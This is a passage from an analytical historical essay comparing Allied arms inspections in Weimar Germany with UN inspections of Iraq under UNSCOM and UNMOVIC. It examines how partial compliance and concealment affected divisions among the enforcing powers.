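The general inspection ran from September 1924 to January 1925 and involved more than 2,000 visits. According to Tanner, inspectors found that Germany had complied in 95% of cases. That percentage counts every case equally, although the remaining defaults included a reconstituted General Staff. Burns and Urquidi stress that Germany had not corrected most of the defaults listed in 1922 and that inspectors found many new ones.

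The findings mattered because Allied troops still occupied the Rhineland and were due under the treaty to leave its northern zone, around Cologne, on 10 January 1925. On 5 January the Allies listed six broad defaults, and they kept their troops in place. Germany complained that it could not answer charges that gave no details. It received a full list only in June, partly because Britain and France disagreed about what it still had to do. France wanted the terms fulfilled "in their widest metaphysical sense", as one commentator put it, while Britain was willing to leave Cologne once Germany had made sufficient progress.

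In their note of June 1925, the Allies listed thirteen violations, with several dozen specific charges. In its report, the commission accused Germany of hiding surplus weapons and the military training of youths, according to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925). But the Allies also accepted the British position in the note, promising that the troops would leave Cologne once Germany had corrected the violations.

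| Date | What the Allies said was outstanding | What the Allies did |
|---|---|---|
| September 1922 | Police, factories, surplus weapons, records, laws on conscription and arms trade | Offered lighter supervision, which Germany declined |
| January 1925 | General Staff, short-term recruits, factories, surplus weapons, police, laws | Stayed in Cologne |
| June 1925 | Thirteen violations | Promised to leave Cologne once Germany corrected them |
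| November 1925 | General Staff, security police, secret military associations | Decided to leave Cologne |
| December 1926 | Eastern fortifications, arms exports | Set a date for withdrawing the commission |

The list shrank in late 1925 partly because Germany acted. On 20 October the arms maker Krupp began demolishing its large gun plants, and three days later Germany sent the Allies a detailed account of what it had done and would do by mid-November. Foch's committee acknowledged "genuine efforts". The same month, Germany, France and Belgium agreed at Locarno to accept their common borders, with Britain and Italy as guarantors. British troops began leaving Cologne on 30 November, with three disputes still open, and the last French and Belgian troops left the zone two months later.

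Germany made little further progress in 1926, and the Allies discovered that it was modernising fortresses on its eastern border. Britain nevertheless proposed a "minimum program" in November as a basis for ending military control. France wanted permanent inspection of the Rhineland but gave way. Days before the Allies agreed to withdraw the commission, the Manchester Guardian reported that the German army had built warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government confirmed the allegations, but the Allies did nothing.

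The commission closed on 31 January 1927. Foch announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *Momentous Transition* called this untrue and said the Allies had settled for a "practical minimum". The Allies had wanted Germany to demolish 88 of the new eastern fortifications, Germany had offered 20, and they agreed on 28. Germany refused to admit an inspection team to check the work but let in individual technical experts, who confirmed the demolitions by the middle of the year.

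### Whether German concessions moved Britain

Much of the evidence suggests that Britain already wanted to end Allied control. It had asked for temporary supervision in 1919, and in April 1920 it vouched for Germany's good faith although Germany had met few of its deadlines. *The Treaty of Versailles, German Disarmament and the International Order* (2023) describes differing British and French views of the purpose of disarmament as influencing the commission's work throughout. In 1926 Britain pressed for withdrawal while the Allies were finding new violations. When Foch complained in 1928 that German officers had appeared in the demilitarised zone, the British representative answered that the matter now belonged to the League and refused to join a protest.

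There is also evidence that German compliance affected Allied decisions. Britain joined the ultimatum of 1921, when Germany had far more disarming left to do, and stayed in Cologne in 1925 until Germany had acted on the list of defaults. Burns and Urquidi write that the Allies were satisfied with German progress when they decided to leave Cologne, but also that the British were impatient to end military control. The ultimatum is imperfect evidence because it also concerned reparations.

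If Germany had defied the Allies completely, Britain would probably have supported some enforcement, at least in 1921. But Britain was reluctant to enforce the terms and already had what it most wanted at sea. Germany's disarmament on land probably ended British support sooner than defiance would have, but it did not cause Britain's disagreement with France.

France changed its position more than Britain did. It wanted permanent limits in 1919 and favoured occupying German territory in 1920, but in 1926 it accepted the commission's withdrawal even though Germany had not met all its obligations. Morgan, whose view Tanner reports, claimed that the Allies withdrew the commission in return for Locarno. If so, Germany obtained its release largely through a concession outside the inspection regime that addressed France's fear of attack but did not settle what the German army was hiding. The Allies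 did not split, because France came to accept the looser standard that Britain had long preferred. Tanner adds that by the end of 1926 a German alliance with the Soviet Union looked more dangerous than German breaches of the Versailles treaty, which gave both governments a reason not to press Germany on the breaches.

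## Iraq and UNSCOM, 1991–1998

The Allies had enforced Germany's disarmament partly by occupying its territory, but the coalition that drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in February 1991 soon began sending its troops home and relied mainly on sanctions. The UN Security Council had cut off nearly all trade with Iraq after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April, it set the terms for lifting the embargo. All five permanent members voted in favour. Cuba cast the only vote against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained (UN Security Council, 1991).

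### What Resolution 687 required

Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and the laboratories and factories used to develop and make them. It also had to renounce nuclear weapons and hand over any material suitable for making them. It had fifteen days to declare what it possessed and where. The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and the Security Council set up a new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), for the rest. Rolf Ekéus of Sweden led UNSCOM until July 1997, when Richard Butler of Australia took over.

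UNSCOM could inspect any site it named, whether or not Iraq had declared it, and it supervised the destruction of banned weapons. Later in 1991 the Council added that inspectors must have unrestricted access, could use their own aircraft, and alone decided which documents and sites were subject to inspection. Iraq had to accept whomever UNSCOM sent, regardless of nationality. Iraq also bore the burden of proof. Charles Duelfer stresses in *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq* that the inspectors' job was to verify Iraq's declarations, not to work out what it was hiding. Duelfer had been UNSCOM's deputy head, so he knew the inspections firsthand but also had a stake in how others judged them.

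The resolution set different tests for lifting the limits on Iraq's exports and imports. Under paragraph 22, other countries could buy Iraqi oil again once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed and approved a fund to compensate the victims of the invasion. Under paragraph 21, the limits on imports depended on a broader review, every sixty days, of "the policies and practices of the Government of Iraq". A government that wanted to keep sanctions for reasons unrelated to weapons could therefore find some support only in paragraph 21.

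Sanctions stayed in place until the Security Council agreed to lift them, so any permanent member could prolong them with a veto. Iraq had to satisfy all five permanent members, including the United States and Britain, to end the sanctions, but it needed only one of them to veto new penalties.

### Cheat and retreat

Before the war Iraq had made large quantities of anthrax and botulinum toxin and loaded some of its biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. Its first declaration, on 18 April 1991, denied that it had any biological weapons programme. A chronology by the United Nations records how the story changed:

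- August 1991: Iraq told the first biological inspection team that it had done research "for defensive military purposes".
- May 1992: its first "full, final and complete disclosure" admitted only a defensive programme.
- 1 July 1995: faced with evidence it could not refute, it admitted an offensive programme but denied having put any agent into weapons.
- August 1995: it admitted that too.

This pattern is usually called "cheat and retreat". Iraq conceded what inspectors could already prove and kept denying the rest. It also sought something in return for each concession. In May 1995, Duelfer writes, Iraq offered to answer Ekéus's questions about biological weapons if he gave the Council a favourable report on missiles and chemical weapons in June. Ekéus could see that the Council's support was weakening, and his report left out some of his experts' doubts. Iraq then made its limited admission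 on 1 July.

On 8 August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, fled to Jordan. He had run the weapons programmes, and Iraq could not know what he would reveal. It withdrew its latest declaration and took UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, to Kamel's chicken farm, where boxes held hundreds of thousands of pages. Iraq claimed that Kamel had hidden them by himself, but Iraqi security officers had trucked the boxes there after he fled, having first burned about a quarter of the documents. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the lids, as if someone had thrown dirt over them.

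These details come from *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report. The group, led by Duelfer, searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. The chapter also describes a second deception. In July 1991, surprised by how thorough the inspections were, Saddam ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq admitted this the following March but had kept too few records to prove it. By the mid-1990s it had essentially no militarily significant stocks left. Its denial that it had such weapons, which was false in 1991, had become largely true, but Iraq had given inspectors good reason to doubt it. Amir al-Saadi, an adviser to Saddam, thought the secret destruction had hurt Iraq as badly as the decision to invade Kuwait.

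The farm documents also led UNSCOM to conclude that Iraq's top leaders had directed the concealment, so it began searching for papers in the offices of people close to Saddam. These searches led to the later disputes over access.

### Early tests of the Council

Iraq obstructed inspectors from June 1991, when its soldiers fired warning shots to keep them away from trucks carrying nuclear equipment. That September it held a team in a car park for four days over documents about its nuclear programme. Iraq gave way when the president of the UN Security Council threatened enforcement.

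In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of its Ministry of Agriculture for three weeks. The United States threatened force, but the Security Council did not. Iraq then agreed to an inspection by a team with no British, French or American members. The team found only signs that someone had removed an archive in the meantime. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq* calls the standoff an early sign of disagreement in the Council. The standoff also showed Iraq that it could influence who inspected it.

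Six months later Iraq banned UNSCOM's aircraft, and American, British and French planes bombed targets in the south. Iraq then let the flights resume. Duelfer counts this as one of only two attacks carried out in support of the inspections. He argues that Iraq learned to keep its obstruction too minor to provoke another attack, since no government would go to war over an official's claim to have lost the key to a room.

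By 1996 Iraq was delaying inspectors for up to 17 hours at sites UNSCOM suspected of holding hidden documents or weapons. The Council condemned the delays in June but did not threaten force, and some members had begun to criticise UNSCOM as too confrontational. Ekéus agreed to special procedures for "sensitive sites" that took account of Iraq's security concerns, but within weeks Iraq was blocking searches of several of them.

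### The exclusion of American inspectors, autumn 1997

In September and October 1997 Iraq turned inspectors away from three places it called presidential sites, but continued to allow inspections elsewhere. On 17 September a team waiting to enter another site filmed people burning documents and tipping the ash into a river. The Security Council passed Resolution 1134 on 23 October, demanding cooperation and warning of new sanctions. Five members abstained, including China, France and Russia.

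Six days later Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, told the Council that Iraq would no longer deal with UNSCOM's American staff and set a deadline for them to leave. He also asked UNSCOM to stop using a U-2 reconnaissance plane that the United States flew for it. Inspectors of other nationalities could stay. UNSCOM kept Americans on its teams, and Iraq blocked the teams that included them.

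On 12 November the Council imposed a travel ban on the Iraqi officials responsible. China, France and Russia could each have vetoed the ban but did not. Iraq expelled the Americans the next day, and Butler withdrew most of the other inspectors as well. The British had similarly refused to inspect Germany without the French and Belgians in 1923. The United States, without the Council's backing, threatened to attack. Russia then negotiated an agreement under which UNSCOM's whole staff, including the Americans, returned on 21 November.

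The Arms Control Association suggests that the abstentions may have encouraged Iraq to bar the Americans. If so, the Council was already divided when Iraq barred them, and Iraq was trying to exploit that division.

### Eight presidential sites, February 1998

The agreement with Russia had not settled access to the presidential sites. Iraq told Butler in December that they remained closed, and by January it had defined them as eight locations. That month it also stopped working with one inspection team, objecting to the number of Americans and Britons on it. The United States and Britain published accounts of what they believed Iraq was hiding, while American-led forces gathered in the region.

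Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Iraq on 23 February. Iraq promised unrestricted access everywhere, including the eight sites. In return, UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "national security, sovereignty and dignity", and a special group led by a commissioner of Annan's choice would visit the eight sites under separate procedures. The Council endorsed these terms on 2 March. Inspectors had entered all eight sites by 4 April, and in May Butler reported that access had improved enough to end the travel ban.

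This form of managed access opened the sites, but Duelfer thinks it badly weakened UNSCOM. Annan had mediated between Iraq and the inspectors as if they were equals, although Resolution 687 required Iraq to satisfy the inspectors. Duelfer adds that the inspectors went to the sites for documents, while Iraq ridiculed the idea that Saddam would keep weapons in his offices.

Access produced little new information. Panels of experts met Iraqi officials between February and April and found that Iraq had not provided enough evidence about missile warheads, the nerve agent VX and biological weapons. The public dispute, however, had been about access to sites, which Iraq had now granted.

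### From partial suspension to air strikes, August–December 1998

Some Council members now wanted to declare Iraq free of nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain resisted, and on 29 July the Council rejected a Russian proposal to end the nuclear investigation. Relations with UNSCOM had also worsened. On 18 July inspectors at Iraq's air force headquarters found a paper listing the chemical munitions Iraq had used in its 1980s war with Iran, but Iraqi officials snatched it from the chief inspector's hands.

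In early August Aziz demanded that Butler certify Iraq's disarmament. Butler refused, and on 5 August Iraq suspended inspections by both UNSCOM and the IAEA, though it still let them monitor sites they already knew. The Council condemned the suspension the next day. In September the Council adopted Resolution 1194, which suspended its reviews of sanctions. The resolution also offered Iraq a comprehensive review of its disarmament, which Iraq had long wanted, if it let inspections resume.

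The Council approved a plan for that review on 30 October. The next day Iraq stopped the monitoring as well. The Council condemned Iraq again on 5 November, while the United States and Britain prepared to attack. Iraq backed down on 14 November, with strikes imminent, and inspectors went back to work. On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq's conduct had prevented any progress on disarmament. He withdrew his staff, and within hours American and British forces began a four-day bombing campaign. The bombing surprised the other Council members, some of whom condemned it. Iraq announced that UNSCOM could never return, and a year later the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC.

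### The case for Iraqi design

The strongest evidence that Iraq tried to divide the Council comes from its oil sales. From December 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to buy food and other civilian goods, and Iraq chose the buyers. Its oil minister, Amir Rashid, later told American interrogators that in early 1997 Aziz and the vice president, Taha Yasin Ramadan, had proposed selling only to "friendly" buyers. They meant countries that would help get sanctions lifted, and individuals with influence over their own governments. Saddam ordered Rashid to do it.

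The US Senate subcommittee's *Report on Oil Allocations Granted to the Russian Presidential Council* (2005) found the same pattern in Iraqi documents, with Russia, France and China as the favoured Security Council members. Russian companies contracted for about $19.3 billion of oil, about 30% of all sales under the programme, according to RFE/RL's account of a later inquiry. Iraq also offered contracts whose value depended on the end of sanctions. In 1997, the Russian company Lukoil received one worth $4 billion to develop part of the Qurna oil field.

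This is evidence of intent, which was mostly missing in the German case, but it is much weaker evidence of effect. The Survey Group warned in *Regime Finance and Procurement* that Iraqi documents often do not confirm that a foreign official accepted an offer, and that some of the trade was legal. It judged the results of Iraq's approach to Russia "mixed" at best, because Russia's political and strategic interests limited how far it would go to help Iraq. Duelfer notes that Iraq gave France far fewer contracts after France supported an American plan to revise sanctions in 2001. Iraq was using trade as a reward, but years of contracts had not secured France's loyalty. Much of the trade also took place after UNSCOM had left.

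Between 1994 and 1998, senior Iraqis repeatedly told Ekéus and Duelfer that Iraq could be Washington's "best friend in the region bar none". They wanted sanctions lifted in return, with Saddam remaining in power.

Dividing the Council may not have been the main motive for Iraq's refusals, since Iraq had other reasons to refuse. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam wanted sanctions lifted but also wanted to keep the expertise to rebuild his weapons later. He feared that thorough inspections would reveal his weakness to Iran, and he was very sensitive about anyone searching his palaces. Iraq kept the air force paper hidden partly because it feared that Iranians would sue over its use of chemical weapons.

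The Survey Group relied heavily on prisoners who faced possible prosecution and had reason to shift blame, although it checked their accounts against captured documents. Before the war, Duelfer had written that Resolution 687 failed because Iraq valued its weapons more than its oil exports. The Survey Group's later report undercut that argument, concluding that ending sanctions was Saddam's first aim throughout and that he had put off any new weapons programme to achieve it.

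### The case for a Council already divided

China, France and Russia were pressing for relief from sanctions by April 1995. That spring France wanted Ekéus to report every month, to assure the Council that he was making progress. Iraq sold no oil under the UN programme until December 1996, so contracts under it cannot explain this pressure. Older trade ties and the prospect of future deals may have contributed.

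American policy gave Iraq less reason to comply. In spring 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States opposed lifting sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed, and clearly implied that they would stay until Saddam was gone. The Arms Control Association points out that this contradicted Resolution 687 and removed Iraq's only inducement to cooperate. Because the United States could veto the lifting of sanctions, Iraq had to take her seriously. Her statement cannot explain the previous six years of obstruction, but it helps explain why Iraq became increasingly interested in evading sanctions instead of satisfying the inspectors.

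American officials could reply that Saddam would have rearmed once the embargo ended. The Survey Group concluded that he wanted to, although it found no written plan. But James Sutterlin of Yale University argued in the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons* that lifting the embargo would not have freed Iraq to rebuild its weapons, because the Council's resolutions required UN monitors to stay. France and Russia could therefore distrust Saddam and still favour lifting sanctions, as long as they had confidence in the monitors.

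Sanctions also hurt Iraqi civilians far more than Iraq's leaders. The Council received UN reports on children's suffering alongside UNSCOM's reports of unresolved questions, and members reasonably asked whether those questions justified the harm. Duelfer compares Saddam to a hijacker who shoots a passenger every fifteen minutes until the plane can take off. The comparison fits insofar as Saddam used civilian suffering as leverage. In 1991 he refused the Council's offer to let Iraq sell oil for food because he thought relief would reduce the pressure to lift sanctions altogether. His government also delayed burying dead infants so that it could parade more coffins through Baghdad. But the suffering was real, and governments that objected to it were not simply repeating Iraqi propaganda.

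Finally, Council members disagreed about whose side UNSCOM was on. Iraq had long accused it of spying for the United States, and in early 1999 news reports alleged that Washington had used the inspections to gather intelligence for its own purposes. The reports came too late to explain the abstentions of 1997, but the suspicion was older. UNSCOM depended on governments for things it lacked, such as the U-2. This dependence invited the kind of distrust that Kleine describes among states sharing one bureaucracy. Iraq also spied on the inspectors. Its agents intercepted their calls, bugged their hotel rooms and tried to recruit Americans among them with promises of future business.

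This distrust extended to laboratory tests. In 1997 UNSCOM took samples from the remains of Iraqi missile warheads, and laboratories found traces left by VX, which Iraq denied ever putting into weapons. American tests in February 1998 confirmed the result, but later French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. Iraq accused the United States of tampering with the samples, and governments could then choose which results to believe.

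### The counterfactual test, crisis by crisis

China, France and Russia treated mild penalties very differently from force, so it helps to consider the two separately when judging whether Iraq's partial cooperation split the Security Council.

| Crisis | What Iraq still allowed | What China, France and Russia did | Did partial cooperation cause the split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1134, October 1997 | Inspections at most other sites | Abstained on a warning of new sanctions | Probably in part |
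| Exclusion of Americans, November 1997 | Inspectors of other nationalities | Let the travel ban pass | No, it narrowed the split over penalties |
| Presidential sites, February 1998 | Other sites, then these on special terms | Let the Council endorse the memorandum | No, it mainly held back the United States |
| Partial suspension, August 1998 | Monitoring of known sites | Let the Council condemn Iraq and offer a review | Unclear |
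| Full halt, 31 October 1998 | No inspections or monitoring | Let the Council condemn Iraq again | No, they did not back force even then |
| Strikes, December 1998 | Inspections, with obstruction | Did not take part | No, for the same reason |

In October 1997, France, Russia and China would not support a Security Council warning of new sanctions against Iraq. Three weeks later, after Iraq had barred American inspectors, they let the Council impose sanctions. Their position hardened when Iraq defied the Council more openly, so the access Iraq was still giving in October probably made it easier for them to abstain. Iraq had gained an advantage by closing only a few sites, and it lost some of that advantage when it began choosing which inspectors to admit. The loss was small because the new sanctions were only a travel ban on selected officials.

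Iraq's behavior in late 1998 suggests that the Security Council would not have agreed on force in 1997 or 1998, however little Iraq allowed. For two weeks from 31 October 1998, Iraq allowed neither inspections nor monitoring, the closest it came to full defiance in this history. The Council condemned Iraq but still left the threat of force to the United States and Britain. The other members might have changed their minds if the halt had lasted longer, but this is much better evidence than anyone has for Britain and France in the 1920s.

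The February memorandum gave the United States and Britain, which were ready to act without the Council, enough reason to hold off. Iraq's retreat in November likewise averted an attack by those two governments and had little to do with winning over the other Council members. Iraq made its largest concessions to the two states it had the least hope of satisfying, because only they were threatening to bomb it.

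Looking at each crisis separately can hide a slower change in how France responded to Iraqi defiance. In January 1993 France bombed Iraq after it banned UNSCOM's flights, though Iraq was also sending men across the Kuwaiti border zone at the time. In November 1998 Iraq banned all of UNSCOM's work, but France was not part of the planned attack. Plausible reasons for the change include trade, the harm sanctions did to civilians, and American policy towards Saddam. Another is that Iraq had by then given up most of its weapons, as a UN panel concluded in March 1999. A French official could reasonably doubt that what remained in dispute in 1998 was worth a war, even while believing that Iraq was still lying about it.

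## Iraq and UNMOVIC, 1999–2003

After the bombing of December 1998, the UN carried out no weapons inspections in Iraq for nearly four years. Iraq's refusal lasted far longer than the two-week halt that autumn, yet it did not unite the Security Council. Diamond (1999), in *Security Council Remains Divided Over Iraqi Arms Regime, Sanctions*, describes two camps in spring 1999. Russia, China and France wanted to draw Iraq back with concessions, while the United States and Britain wanted Iraq to comply before getting any relief. A Russian draft resolution would have lifted sanctions as soon as UN monitors resumed work. Britain and the Netherlands proposed keeping the sanctions but letting Iraq sell unlimited oil, with the UN controlling the money.

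### Resolution 1284

On 17 December 1999 the Council adopted Resolution 1284, which grew out of the British-Dutch draft. It replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Iraq had to give the new inspectors "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any site, and to any official they wished to interview, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. The inspectors would be UN employees, whereas UNSCOM's had remained employees of their own governments. The Council would also supervise UNMOVIC more closely. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's chairman.

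The resolution allowed the Council to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated well for 120 days, including by making progress on a list of "key remaining disarmament tasks". It also removed the limit on Iraq's oil sales.

France, Russia and China were among the four Security Council members that abstained on Resolution 1284. The Washington Institute, a research organisation, reports that the United States had softened the text to meet French and Russian concerns but held firm on sanctions. The resolution offered only to suspend them, and only after months of Iraqi cooperation. That was probably the main reason the three permanent members abstained. Russia, with China's backing, had wanted sanctions lifted when the monitors returned. France also favoured lifting them, though it may have been looking for a compromise.

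Iraq rejected the offer and kept UNMOVIC out for nearly three years. France, Russia and China had abstained on the resolution, so Iraq had little reason to think they would help enforce it.

### The return of the inspectors

On 16 September 2002 Iraq announced that it would accept inspectors without conditions. Blix attributed the decision to appeals by the UN Secretary-General and Arab states, and to pressure from the United States and other countries. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to disarm. The resolution required Iraq to declare all its weapons programmes within weeks and to cooperate immediately, unconditionally and actively. It also allowed inspectors to interview Iraqis in private, inside the country or abroad. Inspections began on 27 November.

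The unanimous vote hid a disagreement about what the inspections were for. In *Iraq Crisis after the Blix Report* (Clawson, Gordon and Eisenstadt, 2003), Patrick Clawson imagines inspectors discovering a stockpile of Iraqi nuclear weapons. He suggests that many Europeans would have concluded that inspections were working and should continue, while many in the Bush administration would have seen the discovery as grounds for war.

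### Three briefings

Blix reported to the Council on Iraq's cooperation on process and on substance. Cooperation on process meant providing access, transport and logistics. Cooperation on substance meant volunteering the evidence that would settle whether Iraq had disarmed, by handing over banned weapons or proving that none were left. Iraq soon gave the inspectors most of what they wanted on process. The final inspection count below runs to the end of February and comes from a UN summary carried by Scoop, a New Zealand news site.

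| Briefing in 2003 | Inspections so far | Private interviews | Al Samoud 2 missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | About 300, at more than 230 sites | 11 people asked, none agreed | Under review, with a request to stop flight tests |
| 14 February | More than 400, at more than 300 sites | 3 held on UNMOVIC's terms | Ruled illegal |
| 7 March | More than 550, at about 350 sites | 38 people asked, 10 agreed | 34 destroyed |

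Blix said in his January briefing, *An Update on Inspection* (2003), that inspectors had entered every site they had asked to see, promptly in all but one case. These included presidential sites, which Iraq had tried to keep closed in 1997 and 1998. His complaints about process included Iraq's refusal to guarantee the safety of a U-2 reconnaissance plane unless the UN accepted new conditions, and demonstrations outside UNMOVIC's offices that officials had probably encouraged.

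Blix criticized Iraq much more harshly on substance. Iraq had submitted a declaration of some 12,000 pages, most of it reprinted from earlier documents. In 1999 it had given a UN panel a document listing an import of some 650 kg of material for growing bacteria, enough to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. It resubmitted that document in December 2002 without the table showing the import, and with the pages renumbered. When UNMOVIC asked for the names of people who had worked on banned weapons, Iraq supplied about 400, although UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500.

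Iraq eventually handed over an air force document that its officials had snatched from an inspector in 1998. The document recorded 13,000 chemical bombs dropped in the war with Iran, but Iraq had previously declared using 19,500. The inspectors had to ask what had happened to the other 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix said that he presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none, but that it was "not enough to open doors" to inspectors.

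Blix's tone had changed by his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003). He said that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. They had tested three-quarters of some 300 samples, and the results matched Iraq's declarations. U-2 flights were about to start. The papers Iraq had given him on anthrax, the nerve agent VX and missiles contained no new evidence, but he thought its list of 83 people who had helped to destroy chemical weapons in 1991 was useful. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, had shown the Council satellite pictures of trucks at a munitions depot as evidence that Iraq was clearing sites before inspections. Blix said that the movement might just as easily have been routine.

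Blix also told the Council that a panel of experts had unanimously found that the Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the 150 km Iraq was allowed. Iraq had itself declared the missile, and the experts relied on Iraqi data. In one test, the missile had flown 183 km. Iraq argued that the missile was legal, then agreed to destroy it.

By 7 March Iraq had destroyed 34 of the missiles under UN supervision, including four training missiles, along with two warheads, a launcher and five engines. In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) called this the first substantial disarmament since the mid-1990s, but said the destruction had stopped that day, he hoped temporarily. Iraq was also digging up a site where it said it had destroyed biological bombs in 1991, and had found eight complete ones. Seven of the ten private interviews had taken place in the previous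 week. Blix accepted that Iraq's recent efforts were "active", or even "proactive", but said that steps taken three or four months after Resolution 1441 could not count as "immediate". He said verifying the main remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

### How governments read the same report

Foreign ministers answered him the same day. PBS NewsHour's *Blix, ElBaradei Deliver Mixed Report on Iraqi Disarmament* (2003) reports that Powell welcomed progress on process and "even some new activity with respect to substance", but still saw a "catalogue of non-cooperation" because Iraq was giving way grudgingly. Britain's Jack Straw also said that Iraq was not complying fully. Igor Ivanov of Russia saw "a process of real disarmament" for the first time in many years. Dominique de Villepin of France concluded that Iraq was less dangerous than in 1991 and said France would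 not support a resolution authorising force.

The ministers disputed some facts. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and Powell defended American claims about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. But Blix's findings supported opposite conclusions, because the ministers applied different tests. Powell and Straw measured Iraq's conduct against the wording of Resolution 1441, which demanded immediate and unconditional cooperation. Ivanov and de Villepin asked whether inspections were making Iraq less dangerous.

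They also drew different lessons from Iraq's reasons for cooperating. According to the United Nations, some Council members argued that Iraq had acted only because of the imminent threat of force. De Villepin wanted to "keep the pressure on Baghdad", but much of it came from American troops whom France did not want to see used. Those troops could not wait indefinitely. Michael Eisenstadt, one of Clawson's co-authors, warned that the army had few units to relieve them and that a summer war would expose them to intense heat. France could reply that Blix had asked only for months, but its policy still depended on an American threat that would become harder to sustain.

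The United States went to war before the inspectors had finished their work. *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) reports that inspectors worked until 17 March and left the next day, and that the war began on 19 March. Blix presented UNMOVIC's list of remaining disarmament tasks to the Council that same day, as Resolution 1284 required.

### The cheater's dilemma

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of banned weapons, only remnants from before 1991. Iraq's main claim, that it no longer had such stockpiles, was true, but Iraq had failed to prove it even as an invasion force gathered.

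Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, explains this failure in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020). She argues that Iraq's leaders could not get sanctions lifted by continuing to deny their past programmes, but that further admissions also made relief unlikely. Each admission exposed an earlier lie and gave other governments a new reason to suspect that Iraq was hiding more.

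In an Oxford seminar, *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), Braut-Hegghammer used captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors to describe a debate among Iraq's leaders in early 1995 over whether to admit to their biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz wanted to confess and end the matter. Hussein Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden the biological weapons within its declarations about chemical ones, so a confession would reopen every file. They compromised, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied making weapons, a claim nobody was likely to believe.

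The dilemma worsened in late 2002, when a new admission could help the case for war as well as prolong sanctions. Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraqi officials removed historical details from their new declaration, even some that Iraq had already disclosed, because they feared that others would treat them as violations. This may explain the missing table that Blix noticed, although Braut-Hegghammer does not mention the table. Iraq also ordered its staff never to use the words "nerve gas" in their communications, because it had none and wanted to avoid misunderstandings. Outsiders took such precautions as attempts to hide evidence.

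Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 also destroyed some of the proof, so nobody could fully verify how many it had once had. In February 2003 Iraq suggested technical ways to measure the anthrax it had poured into the ground, but Blix pointed out in March that the results would still not show how much it had made. He was puzzled that Iraq could list the people who had moved the weapons in 1991 but had no record of the quantities. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that June, he said Iraq might have destroyed the documents along with the weapons, but could not destroy all the people who had taken part.

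Saddam also had trouble getting his own state to cooperate. Some of his senior officials did not believe him when he told them Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Braut-Hegghammer describes senior officials spending hours pleading with staff to believe the order to help inspectors was genuine. Some staff still hid documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens because they planned to sell them or expected the regime to fall. An inspector who found such papers could not tell whether the government or one employee had hidden them.

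Iraq could have disclosed some of what it withheld. Braut-Hegghammer writes that in the 1990s Iraq refused to implicate its security services, which had carried out much of the secret weapons destruction and had tested biological weapons on prisoners. In early 2002, officials considered publishing Iraq's old weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut American and British claims. They decided against it, partly to protect former suppliers and keep details of Iraq's missiles secret. The reasons she found in their correspondence did not include any continuing weapons programmes.

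In the interview, Blix also suggested that Iraq may have wanted its enemies to wonder whether it still had weapons, or that its officials may have been too proud to concede more than the resolutions required. He doubted that a government would keep up such a bluff until it was occupied. Braut-Hegghammer's account explains more of Iraq's conduct in the final months, when the government was trying to show that it had disarmed. But some of her evidence comes from the private papers of officials who had reason to keep documents that showed them cooperating.

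### What Iraq's failure to prove disarmament showed

A state with hidden weapons might admit inspectors but withhold proof that it had disarmed, and so might a disarmed state with poor records and a history of lying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that Iraq has stockpiles. Iraq then opens its sites but leaves the old questions unresolved. If an armed Iraq would do this 90% of the time and a disarmed Iraq 60% of the time, the observer should raise the estimate only to about 78%.

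If the inspectors had an even chance of discovering any stockpiles that existed, finding none should lower the observer's estimate to 64%, below where it started. The real inspectors had another reason for doubt. They had visited many sites suggested by intelligence agencies, but Blix told Arms Control Today that only three of these tips led to anything and that none of the finds involved weapons of mass destruction.

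Partial cooperation was therefore weak evidence that Iraq had weapons, although it was strong evidence that Iraq had not met its obligations. The Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq, so an incomplete account was a failure to comply even if Iraq was hiding nothing. Blix said that he had explicitly warned against assuming that weapons "not accounted for" existed. An essay on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, argues that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States demanded incontrovertible evidence of disarmament. If so, Iraq probably could not have fully met that demand, however willing it had become.

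### Whether Iraq's concessions split the Council

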